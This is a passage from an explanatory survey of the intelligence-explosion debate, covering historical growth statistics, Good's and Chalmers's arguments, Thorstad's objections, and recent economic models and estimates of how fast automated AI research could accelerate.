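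Roodman returned to continuous acceleration with better statistics. His model lets the growth rate depend on the size of the economy and adds random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries. When the model is fitted to world product since 10,000 BC, the growth rate rises with the 0.55th power of output, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. In the model's projections, output becomes infinite, with 2047 as the median year, and the probability that this never happens is about 10^−69. That probability assumes the equation will hold forever, and Roodman points out that the projection conflicts with the laws of physics. He takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could either speed up greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

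Roodman treats the agricultural and industrial revolutions as small deviations from a single curve of accelerating growth. Hanson sees them as almost the only accelerations there have been, with the growth rate otherwise roughly constant. Sandberg notes that Hanson's view contradicts the claim that growth has been accelerating recently.

The studies of population and world product rely on overlapping data, so they do not confirm long-run acceleration independently. There were no economic statistics for most of this period, so scholars reconstructed world product largely from population. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains that one of the two main long-run series combines Kremer's population estimates with later income data. For the years before 1500, the other draws heavily on the same population atlas that Kremer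 used. Any errors in that atlas about the distant past would therefore affect all these studies.

### Productivity and the cost of new ideas

Modern records are far more reliable, and they show little acceleration. Kremer notes that growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century and did not make a comparable jump in the twentieth. Roodman reports that it has averaged 1.7% a year in the United States since 1820, and adds that economists have no simple theory of why it should be so steady. Their standard models produce constant growth only if economists assume it.

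Productivity may not even grow exponentially. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital do not explain, rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages. An index that starts at 100 and gains two points a year grows by 2% at first, but by only 1% once it reaches 200. They also find that professional forecasts fit this pattern better than the exponential one.

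*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), an earlier version of this work, looked further back and found that the yearly steps became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, links the last two dates to railways and the electrification of factories. It objects that the long-run record still curves upwards, so the frequency and size of these breaks matter more than the straight lines between them. This pattern of long steady periods and occasional jumps is closer to Hanson's account than to Kurzweil's.

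Part of the reason may be that new ideas are getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues argued in 2020. Their estimate for the United States, as Roodman reports it, implies that keeping the same growth rate takes about 8.6 times as much research effort each time the level of technology doubles. Under a similar, older rule, which Sandberg calls Rescher's law, the total number of first-rate scientific findings grows with the logarithm of total investment, so exponentially rising investment yields only a steady flow of them.

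These findings count against the first half of Kurzweil's law, that better tools make the next advance easier, but fit the second half, that more resources pour in. On this reading, growth has stayed steady because societies added researchers and money fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. Roodman argues that falling returns to research do not rule out acceleration, because extra output can also pay for more capital, people and research. Whether that feedback is strong enough to accelerate growth is a separate question from whether each new idea takes more research than the last.

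### Nordhaus's tests

Cheap computing could still transform growth, but only if it can replace other inputs. Nordhaus observes that consumers cannot eat electronic output, and that most production still needs labour, energy and materials. In his model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. If it is below one, the inputs that computers cannot replace limit growth across the whole economy, however cheap computing becomes. If it is above one, information capital such as computers and software gradually takes over production, and growth accelerates without limit. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

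From this, Nordhaus derived seven changes that should become visible in advance. He looked for them in US data and found two.

| Expected change | US record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose productivity rises fastest | The shift in spending slightly reduced growth in consumption | Negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | 1.3% a year on average, 1949–2014, with no lasting upturn | Negative |
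| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods become cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate | Down 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output in all three periods | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Intellectual property, including software, rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
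| Wage growth accelerates | 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in 1990–2000 and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Even the two positive results imply that the Singularity is far off. Nordhaus defines it as the time when the economy grows by more than 20% a year, which in his simulation happens once capital receives about 80% of income. If the trend since 2000 continues, the United States would reach that share around 2100, give or take twenty years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to rise that far.

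Official statistics miss much of what computers provide because so many online services are free. Nordhaus estimated the value of these services from the time people spend online. On his assumptions, omitting them lowered measured productivity growth by about 0.04 percentage points a year, far too little to hide an acceleration. A more serious limitation is that his data stop around 2014. They show that half a century of rapidly improving computers had not yet set off runaway growth, when computers could still do only a small part of what people do at work.

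### What past growth cannot settle

Sandberg concludes from growth models that if skilled minds became cheap to copy, whether as AI or as computer simulations of human brains, extremely rapid growth would probably follow. He therefore suggests watching for progress towards such minds. No historical series from Kremer's to Nordhaus's includes an example of them, because people did all the research behind the trends.

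Sandberg doubts that such data can confirm or refute an intelligence explosion, because looking for the Singularity in past growth assumes that it comes from a large process already under way. That assumption fits Kurzweil's version, but Good's explosion depends on what machines can do, so it could happen after a century of slow growth or fail to happen during a century of fast growth. Such data cannot test the prediction horizon either, since even a perfect record of economic growth would not show whether people could foresee what a superhuman mind would do.

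## Why would machines that design machines lead to an intelligence explosion?

The case for an intelligence explosion rests on an argument about machines that are better than people at designing machines, because past growth cannot show whether an explosion will happen. I. J. Good made that argument in a single paragraph in 1965. Philosophers have since restated it more rigorously and criticized it.

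### Good's argument

Good's reasoning has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

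I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes this condition in his essay.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps, but step 4 does not follow from step 3. One reason is that a machine might design better machines than people can without being able to design one better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, answers that people designed the first machine, so if it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The second machine is a better designer than the first, so it can design something more intelligent than anything the first could, including the second machine itself. The same reasoning applies to the third.

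This gives a long series of better and better machines, but that need not amount to an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and each machine scores 10% higher than the one before. The score passes 10,000 after 49 generations. If the gain halves each time instead, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the score never gets past about 121, even though every machine still designs one better than itself.

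*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Good assumed the design step could be repeated. The paper therefore uses "recursive self-improvement" for any such process, whether the gains explode, speed up progress by some multiple or soon fizzle out. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) observes that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next arrive sooner, because computing power may run short and new designs may cost more to test.

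### Chalmers's version

Chalmers replaces Good's single leap with three. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs as follows, provided that no "defeater" intervenes at any step:

1. People will create AI before long.
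2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so he is defending something much slower than the explosions many futurists describe. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

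For the first premise he argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He also argues that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to do it faster. He later gave this second argument less weight, because intelligence may be extraordinarily unlikely to evolve, and anyone able to wonder about it would still live on a planet where it had.

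The second premise depends on the method that produces AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and so get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because improving the process does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain isn't obviously extendible either, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. But programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution can almost always be improved. Chalmers expects AI to come either from an extendible method or from one, such as brain simulation, that would help researchers find an extendible method.

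The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that nobody can extend a method without limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that the second premise needs only a small step past the human level, after which more intelligent machines would come up with new methods.

The explosion would never begin if people were already close to the highest possible intelligence, or if they happened to be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached such a limit, and nothing in the argument suggests that it has. Even if there were such a limit, research could speed up a great deal, because people could run many copies of a human-level machine on fast computers.

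### Do more intelligent machines design proportionately better ones?

The third premise contains Good's argument. In Chalmers's preferred version, each generation must be more intelligent than the last by at least some fixed factor, which rules out the shrinking gains of the second series above. McDermott objected that a series with shrinking gains would converge, and Chalmers could reply that he had excluded it by definition. But the definition gives no reason to expect each machine to achieve a gain as large as the one before.

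That reason has to come from what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the thesis that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. His argument needs this to hold only for one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach AI++. The process could also start below the human level, if a less intelligent machine could design a better version of itself. This partly answers the critic Toby Walsh's complaint, summarised in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), that believers in the Singularity treat human intelligence as a special threshold.

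The thesis can also be about abilities other than intelligence. If better programmers can write programs that are proportionately better at programming, then programming ability would explode, along with any ability that increases with it, such as scientific reasoning. Chalmers admits that it is an open question which abilities would increase with it. An explosion in programming ability might do little to improve wisdom or the ability to make peace.

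His direct evidence for proportionality is slight. He expects a 10% gain in intelligence to lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. He also suggests that Alan Turing was only somewhat better than an average person at designing systems, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults in the Turing example. Turing worked when computing was new and easy discoveries remained, so his success can't show that gains would stay proportionate over many generations. The example also confuses intelligence with the ability to design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers.

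Chalmers can avoid the second fault by talking about design ability throughout. Thorstad replies that Turing's machines may have had no design ability, and that Turing's own design ability was probably far above average, not slightly above it. Some later machines clearly do have design ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions AI that found better ways to train neural networks and multiply matrices. These examples show that machines can help to design machines, but not that the gains are proportionate, and Thorstad's first criticism still stands.

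A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley suggested a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the pupils' brains would eventually reduce the gains. A machine's designers can change its hardware and algorithms, while a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has. This difference shows only that machine design could escape the limit set by pupils' brains. Chalmers says that the success of his own argument may depend largely on proportionality, for which he has no knockdown case.

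He considers defeaters a more likely obstacle, especially a lack of motivation. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ might decide that creating a successor is against its interests. When he discussed this at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, for fear that another country would build it first. He adds that a single AI+ that greatly valued creating more intelligent successors might be enough to start the explosion, but only if it came first, because other AI+ systems might otherwise stop it.

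### How long could the gains continue?

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence. He denies that their intelligence would then grow ever faster until it was several orders of magnitude beyond ours. Even steady exponential growth may be too slow for that. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

Thorstad first argues that sustained growth of this kind would be so unusual that only very strong evidence could make it credible. A commenter on the forum post *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* replies that world output has grown hyperbolically over the long run, so more such growth would not be extraordinary. This reply is weak, because output growth has not accelerated for half a century, and the commenter concedes that output and intelligence are different things. Still, Thorstad's point is about how confident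 anyone should be, and he gives no mechanism here that would slow the machines' improvement.

Thorstad's second reason is that research gets harder as it progresses. He compares it to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The research productivity behind Moore's law fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad expects machines to face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

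The best reply is that harder problems don't slow progress if research grows faster than the difficulty. If each doubling of machine intelligence requires 50% more research than the last but also doubles the research machines do in a year, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research as the last, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows. We can't tell from the philosophical argument which case is closer to the truth.

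Thorstad's objection limits how long an explosion could last, but it allows for a large increase in the speed of research before the explosion ends. In the discussion under Harris's *Summary against the singularity hypothesis*, a defender of Thorstad's paper agrees that diminishing returns are not decisive alone, because one can always assume stronger growth to offset them. Thorstad also grants that they may not be a serious problem for research that goes only a little beyond what people know today.

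The third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit but the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Building factories, mining materials and generating power all take time, and a delay in any of them could hold up the rest. Many sceptics would add experiments, since researchers have to test new ideas on large computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as a question of whether computing power and research labour can replace each other.

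Another participant in the discussion of *Summary against the singularity hypothesis* thinks researchers can often work around bottlenecks. When data are scarce, they can look for algorithms that need less data, or use computers to generate more. When better algorithms are hard to find, they can use more data and computing power. A designer can also remove a slow component instead of speeding it up. This reply works only where there is a substitute, and some experiments may not have one. But even in Thorstad's example, research could go almost ten times as fast, so the bottleneck limits the acceleration without preventing it.

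His fourth reason is physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and designers can put only so much energy through a circuit before it overheats. Some of these limits are close, but they apply to particular technologies. The limits physics sets on computers in general are much further off. Sandberg calculates that a one-kilogram system about a metre in size could hold at most about 10^43 bits, roughly 10^30 times as much as a one-terabyte disk. Chalmers thinks human brains are nowhere near the physical limits of intelligence, and that foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI+. Physics therefore limits how far an explosion could go, but it is less clear that physics could prevent one from starting.

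Shortages of energy or money are a more immediate problem. Chalmers classes resource limits as defeaters, though he admits that one could also describe them as a lack of the relevant capacity. He predicts AI++ only in the absence of defeaters, so a shortage that stopped the explosion would not contradict his conclusion. But the more such obstacles he counts as defeaters, the less we can infer from his conclusion about what will actually happen.

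Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had led to only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

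This result depends partly on the scale. Chess players use Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Chalmers accepts that his own argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so the choice of scale matters for both sides. Better software also raises performance without new hardware, and machines that design machines could improve software too. Thorstad has a good case that faster chips alone would not produce an intelligence explosion, but a weaker case that machines able to find better designs would not.

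Some of the disagreement is about how much growth an explosion requires. One reader of *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* asks why a few days of explosive growth would not be enough, since history would change once people were no longer the most intelligent agents. The reply is that brief acceleration produces something like the rise in population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. That seems right if machines stop slightly above the human level, but less clear if they stop far above it. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do by enough to matter for safety.

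### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom's defence, in *Superintelligence*, makes the assumptions about growth more explicit. As Thorstad sets it out, a machine's intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the machine, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each additional unit of intelligence. If the machine does the design work itself and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, the growth of its intelligence depends on how recalcitrance changes.

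| Recalcitrance | Rate of increase in intelligence | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | Proportional to I² | Hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a definite date |
| Stays constant | Proportional to I | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to I | Constant | Linear |

Bostrom's model uses the first row and adds a constant amount of human effort. In the model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

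Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Three are ways of improving a machine quickly: refining the first brain simulation, giving a machine far more to read, and running it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason why the gains would continue for long. For instance, humanity already has access to everything in the Library of Congress, and this has not made it superintelligent. Bostrom's other two reasons are that a single software insight might be enough, and that a machine might reach a point where its general reasoning lets it improve itself rapidly. Thorstad replies that these restate the hope for rapid improvement without adding evidence.

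Bostrom appeals to history to support the claim that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He argues that if machines doubled in capacity every 18 months while human effort stayed constant, each additional unit of capacity must have become easier to obtain. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since keeping up Moore's law took eighteen times as much research by 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

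That conclusion does not follow from the research figures alone, because recalcitrance measures the effort per unit of improvement, not per doubling. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies hardware capacity by about three million, so each additional unit of capacity took far less effort in 2014 than in 1971, even with eighteen times as much research. If intelligence had grown in proportion to hardware capacity, recalcitrance would have fallen steeply, much as Bostrom assumes. If each doubling of capacity added only a fixed amount of intelligence, as the chess ratings suggest, each unit of intelligence would have taken eighteen times as much effort by 2014. Thorstad's objection to Bostrom therefore depends on his claim that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware capacity, which in turn depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

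### Is it intelligence that explodes, or only speed?

Machines could also become much faster without becoming more intelligent. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described such a speed explosion in 1985, and Yudkowsky's series of ever shorter doublings in computing speed is a version of it. Chalmers considers a speed explosion logically independent of an intelligence explosion but thinks the two would work well together. If each machine in Yudkowsky's series were also 10% more intelligent than its designer, and no physical limits intervened, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years.

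*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes a scenario in which neither insiders nor outsiders would observe an intelligence explosion. A society of software minds lives in a simulated world on ever faster computers. If the minds and their world speed up equally, the inhabitants notice no change except that events outside seem to slow down. People outside see the society speed up until they can no longer follow it. Eventually it may look like random noise to them, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise.

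If the extra computing power goes into creating more minds instead, no individual becomes more intelligent, although the society may produce inventions faster. An ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter doubts that this effect continues indefinitely as a group grows. If the minds speed up but their surroundings do not, the minds have more time to think before each decision and should decide better, until they run out of useful information to think about.

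Chalmers expects an explosion to be easier to notice than Hutter does. Some processes would probably stay at their old speed, so the inhabitants could compare themselves with those. Better algorithms would also change what the minds could do, not just their speed.

Walsh's simpler objection to relying on speed is that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks. This is a good argument against treating a speed explosion as an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't refute Good, who was writing about machines that design better machines, not merely faster ones.

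Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. If the world consisted only of noughts and crosses, nobody could do better than the perfect strategy, however fast their computer. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although finding it would take an impractical amount of computing. For the real world, Hutter and Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave every possible agent a score between zero and one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, has the top score, which machines could approach but never reach.

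A maximum score does not settle whether an intelligence explosion is possible, because the scale is again partly a choice. As a chess program's score I rises steadily to 1, the quantity 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity, though the program's play hardly changes near the end. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess. But he also notes that a tiny advantage can decide who wins a contest, and he doubts that people are anywhere near the maximum. If they are far below it, machines could become incomprehensible to them without exceeding it.

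Machines would not need to be much more intelligent than people to have an enormous effect. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks that running more machines at greater speed could be enough to produce something close to AI++, even if algorithms could not be improved much. Such a being would still have to wait for any experiment that it could not speed up or simulate.

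## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

Good and Chalmers argue that machines could design ever better machines. Whether each improvement would come sooner than the last depends on which grows faster, the machines' capacity for research or the difficulty of the research. Growth equations make this comparison precise, and economists and AI researchers have recently tried to estimate realistic values for their parameters.

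### Three kinds of growth

Sandberg's equation X′ = gX^φ can describe AI as well as knowledge in general. For AI, X is the capability of AI systems, g sets the initial pace, and φ measures how strongly existing capability helps to produce more. The table starts from X = 1 with g = 0.1 a year.

| φ | X after 10 years | X after 19 years | First three doublings (years) | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
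| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6 | Slows down but never stops |
| 1 | 2.72 | 6.7 | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 | Reaches infinity at year 20 |

The three curves differ little at first. An exponent above 1 doesn't guarantee that anything dramatic happens soon. With φ = 1.1, X reaches infinity only after 100 years, and after ten years it is 2.87, barely more than in the exponential case.

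Theorists disagree about whether φ could exceed 1. Sandberg describes a discussion in which Kurzweil told Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec that he found a value above 1 hard to justify theoretically. Some economists rule it out because knowledge cannot become infinite, but Sandberg argues that the equation need not hold forever. He notes that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

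A process passes Yudkowsky's chain-reaction test, which sets a different threshold, if each improvement triggers more than one other on average. Below that threshold, progress eventually stops, whereas with φ = 0.5 it only slows down. Above it, if each round of improvements is 10% larger than the last and every round takes equally long, growth is exponential. The percentage growth rate increases only if the rounds get shorter or the multiplier rises. A process can therefore pass the test without its growth becoming infinite at a definite date.

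### Solomonoff's model

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, applied this kind of reasoning to computer science itself. His model starts once machines have roughly human ability in science and engineering. The human computer science community counts as 1 and stays constant, c is the size of the whole community including machines, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is annual spending on machines. He made two assumptions:

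- Money buys artificial scientists, so c′ = Rx.
- Computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to c. It doubles every four years with human scientists alone, and every two years once there are as many artificial scientists as human ones.

Together these give c′ = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, where A is about 0.173. Once c is large, the squared term dominates and the model behaves like the growth equation with φ = 2. R = 1 means that a year's spending at the initial prices would buy machines equal to the entire human community. In that case c reaches infinity after about 4.5 years, compared with about 11 years at R = 0.1 and about 21 at R = 0.01. Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore makes the time less than five times as long.

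Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would roughly match the computer science community. They would have cost 100 billion dollars then, but 100 million forty years later. Spending ten million dollars a year from that point corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinity in 2036. Solomonoff predicted only that the community would become at least 100 times as large, and did not take the infinity literally.

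The model's main weakness is its assumption that research never gets harder. In the model, doubling the number of scientists always doubles the percentage growth rate of computing power, but in fact keeping up Moore's law has taken more and more research. Solomonoff even suspected that he had been too cautious about large machines, arguing in an afterthought that multiplying a machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n, because its parts would communicate better than separate scientists do. Most later models assume that the output of large numbers of researchers grows less than proportionally, because researchers tend to duplicate one another's work.

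### Returns to research

The growing difficulty of research is central to Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen if AI did all the research at an AI company while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Progress would then have to come from software, which includes algorithms, training methods and data. Better software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.

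Whether self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles each time the total research put into it doubles. If r is 2, doubling total research makes software four times as good. Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But the AI workforce has also doubled and does twice as much research per month, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

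| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | First five doublings (days) | When software reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 30, 36, 42, 50, 60 | Never |
| 1 | 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 | Day 275 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 30, 21, 15, 11, 7.5 | Day 102 |

This is the earlier growth equation with φ = 2 − 1/r, so r = 2 corresponds to φ = 1.5. Real software would hit physical limits long before infinity. As it approached them, r would fall below 1 and progress would slow.

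Progress can also be fast while it is fading. Eth and Davidson calculate that with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. The first doublings could be short because automation would greatly enlarge the workforce. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so in 2025 the computers that trained such a model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. Eth and Davidson expected this number to reach many millions within a few years.

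### Estimating r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson use a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on large problems. For research effort, they use the growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States, about 7% a year, which gives an r of around 4. They warn that the assumptions behind this figure are questionable.

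They put more weight on work by the research group Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. For computer vision, Epoch's central estimate of r is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. The vision estimate concerns the compute needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one.

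Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing rapidly, and some may have depended on that growth. The final range therefore includes both the case where self-improvement speeds up and the case where it fades.

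More recent estimates are somewhat higher but still uncertain. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

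### How many years of progress could fit into one?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Houlden worked out how large such an explosion might be. They started from the computer vision estimate and adjusted it step by step.

| Reason for the adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
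| Developers improve models after the main training too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines that make new methods possible | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The final value is only just above 1, and several steps depend largely on judgement. The adjustment for capability doubles r, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the final value would be 0.6, and progress would fade from the start. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6.

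They also account for researchers getting in one another's way and for the role of computing power in research. Each doubling then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p measures how much the pace of research rises when a company adds more AI researchers at once. Their median value for p is 0.3. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the one before, compared with 89% in the simpler model, so progress accelerates much more gently.

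Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. They assume that software has recently contributed half of all progress and that computing power stays fixed, so three years of overall progress would require six years' worth of software progress.

These results depend mostly on how much software progress speeds up when automation arrives. In the simulation, it becomes 2 to 32 times as fast at that point, with a median of 8. If the pace then stayed constant, fitting three years of progress into one would require at least a sixfold jump, and fitting in ten years would require at least a twentyfold jump. Under the simulation's assumed distribution, the chances of such jumps are 60% and 17%, almost the same as the final results. This means that later acceleration and fading roughly cancel out on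 average over the first year. The estimate of the jump comes partly from a survey of five researchers, whose answers ranged from a twofold to a twentyfold speed-up in overall progress.

### Feedback before full automation

AI can accelerate its own development before it does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this feedback with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms change how hard the next discovery is (elasticity a). They also make AI more capable (elasticity b), which makes research more productive (elasticity c). If a + bc is greater than 1, progress accelerates even without growth in human labour or computing power.

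For example, if a = 0.4, b = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the total is 0.8 and progress fades. If AI becomes more useful in research and c rises to 1, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that real progress would cross the threshold if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI ability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. This suggests that the feedback wasn't yet strong enough in September 2026 to make progress accelerate, but they find that it has been getting stronger.

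Crossing the threshold need not lead to a long explosion, because the elasticities can change. Tasks that only people can do might limit progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which better AI expands research capacity: it makes AI labour more plentiful, and it reduces the share of tasks that need a person. In the paper's model, the weaker effect eventually limits growth. If more plentiful AI labour alone would give returns of 2, but reducing the share of human tasks gives only 0.8, there is no explosion, no matter how many copies of the AI a company runs.

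Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might get rapidly better at research benchmarks without becoming much more useful elsewhere. An acceleration in AI research would then have little immediate effect on the economy.

### Would AI researchers run out of computing power?

The most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers would need computers to test their ideas. A thousand times as many researchers sharing the same computers could each run only a thousandth as many experiments. How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments.

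Economists often model the pace of research with the formula (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where L is research labour, C is computing power and both start at 1. When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If labour then becomes unlimited while computing power stays at 1, research speeds up by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ), which is 4 for ρ = −0.5, 32 for ρ = −0.2 and 1,024 for ρ = −0.1. The objection that limited computing power would prevent a large speed-up is therefore decisive at ρ = −0.5 but almost irrelevant at ρ = −0.1. Davidson discusses the case of ρ = −0.2, in which unlimited AI labour makes software progress about 30 times as fast, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*

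A reader objected that the ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit. Davidson replied under the post that he found this persuasive and had moved further towards values of ρ closer to zero. But he thought the argument was weaker if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models. Such experiments need more computing power as the models grow, so a company with ten times the computing power may not be able to run more of them.

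In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two appear to be substitutes when the estimate uses total research computing, but complements when it accounts for the growing size of leading AI models. The result therefore depends on how large experiments need to be.

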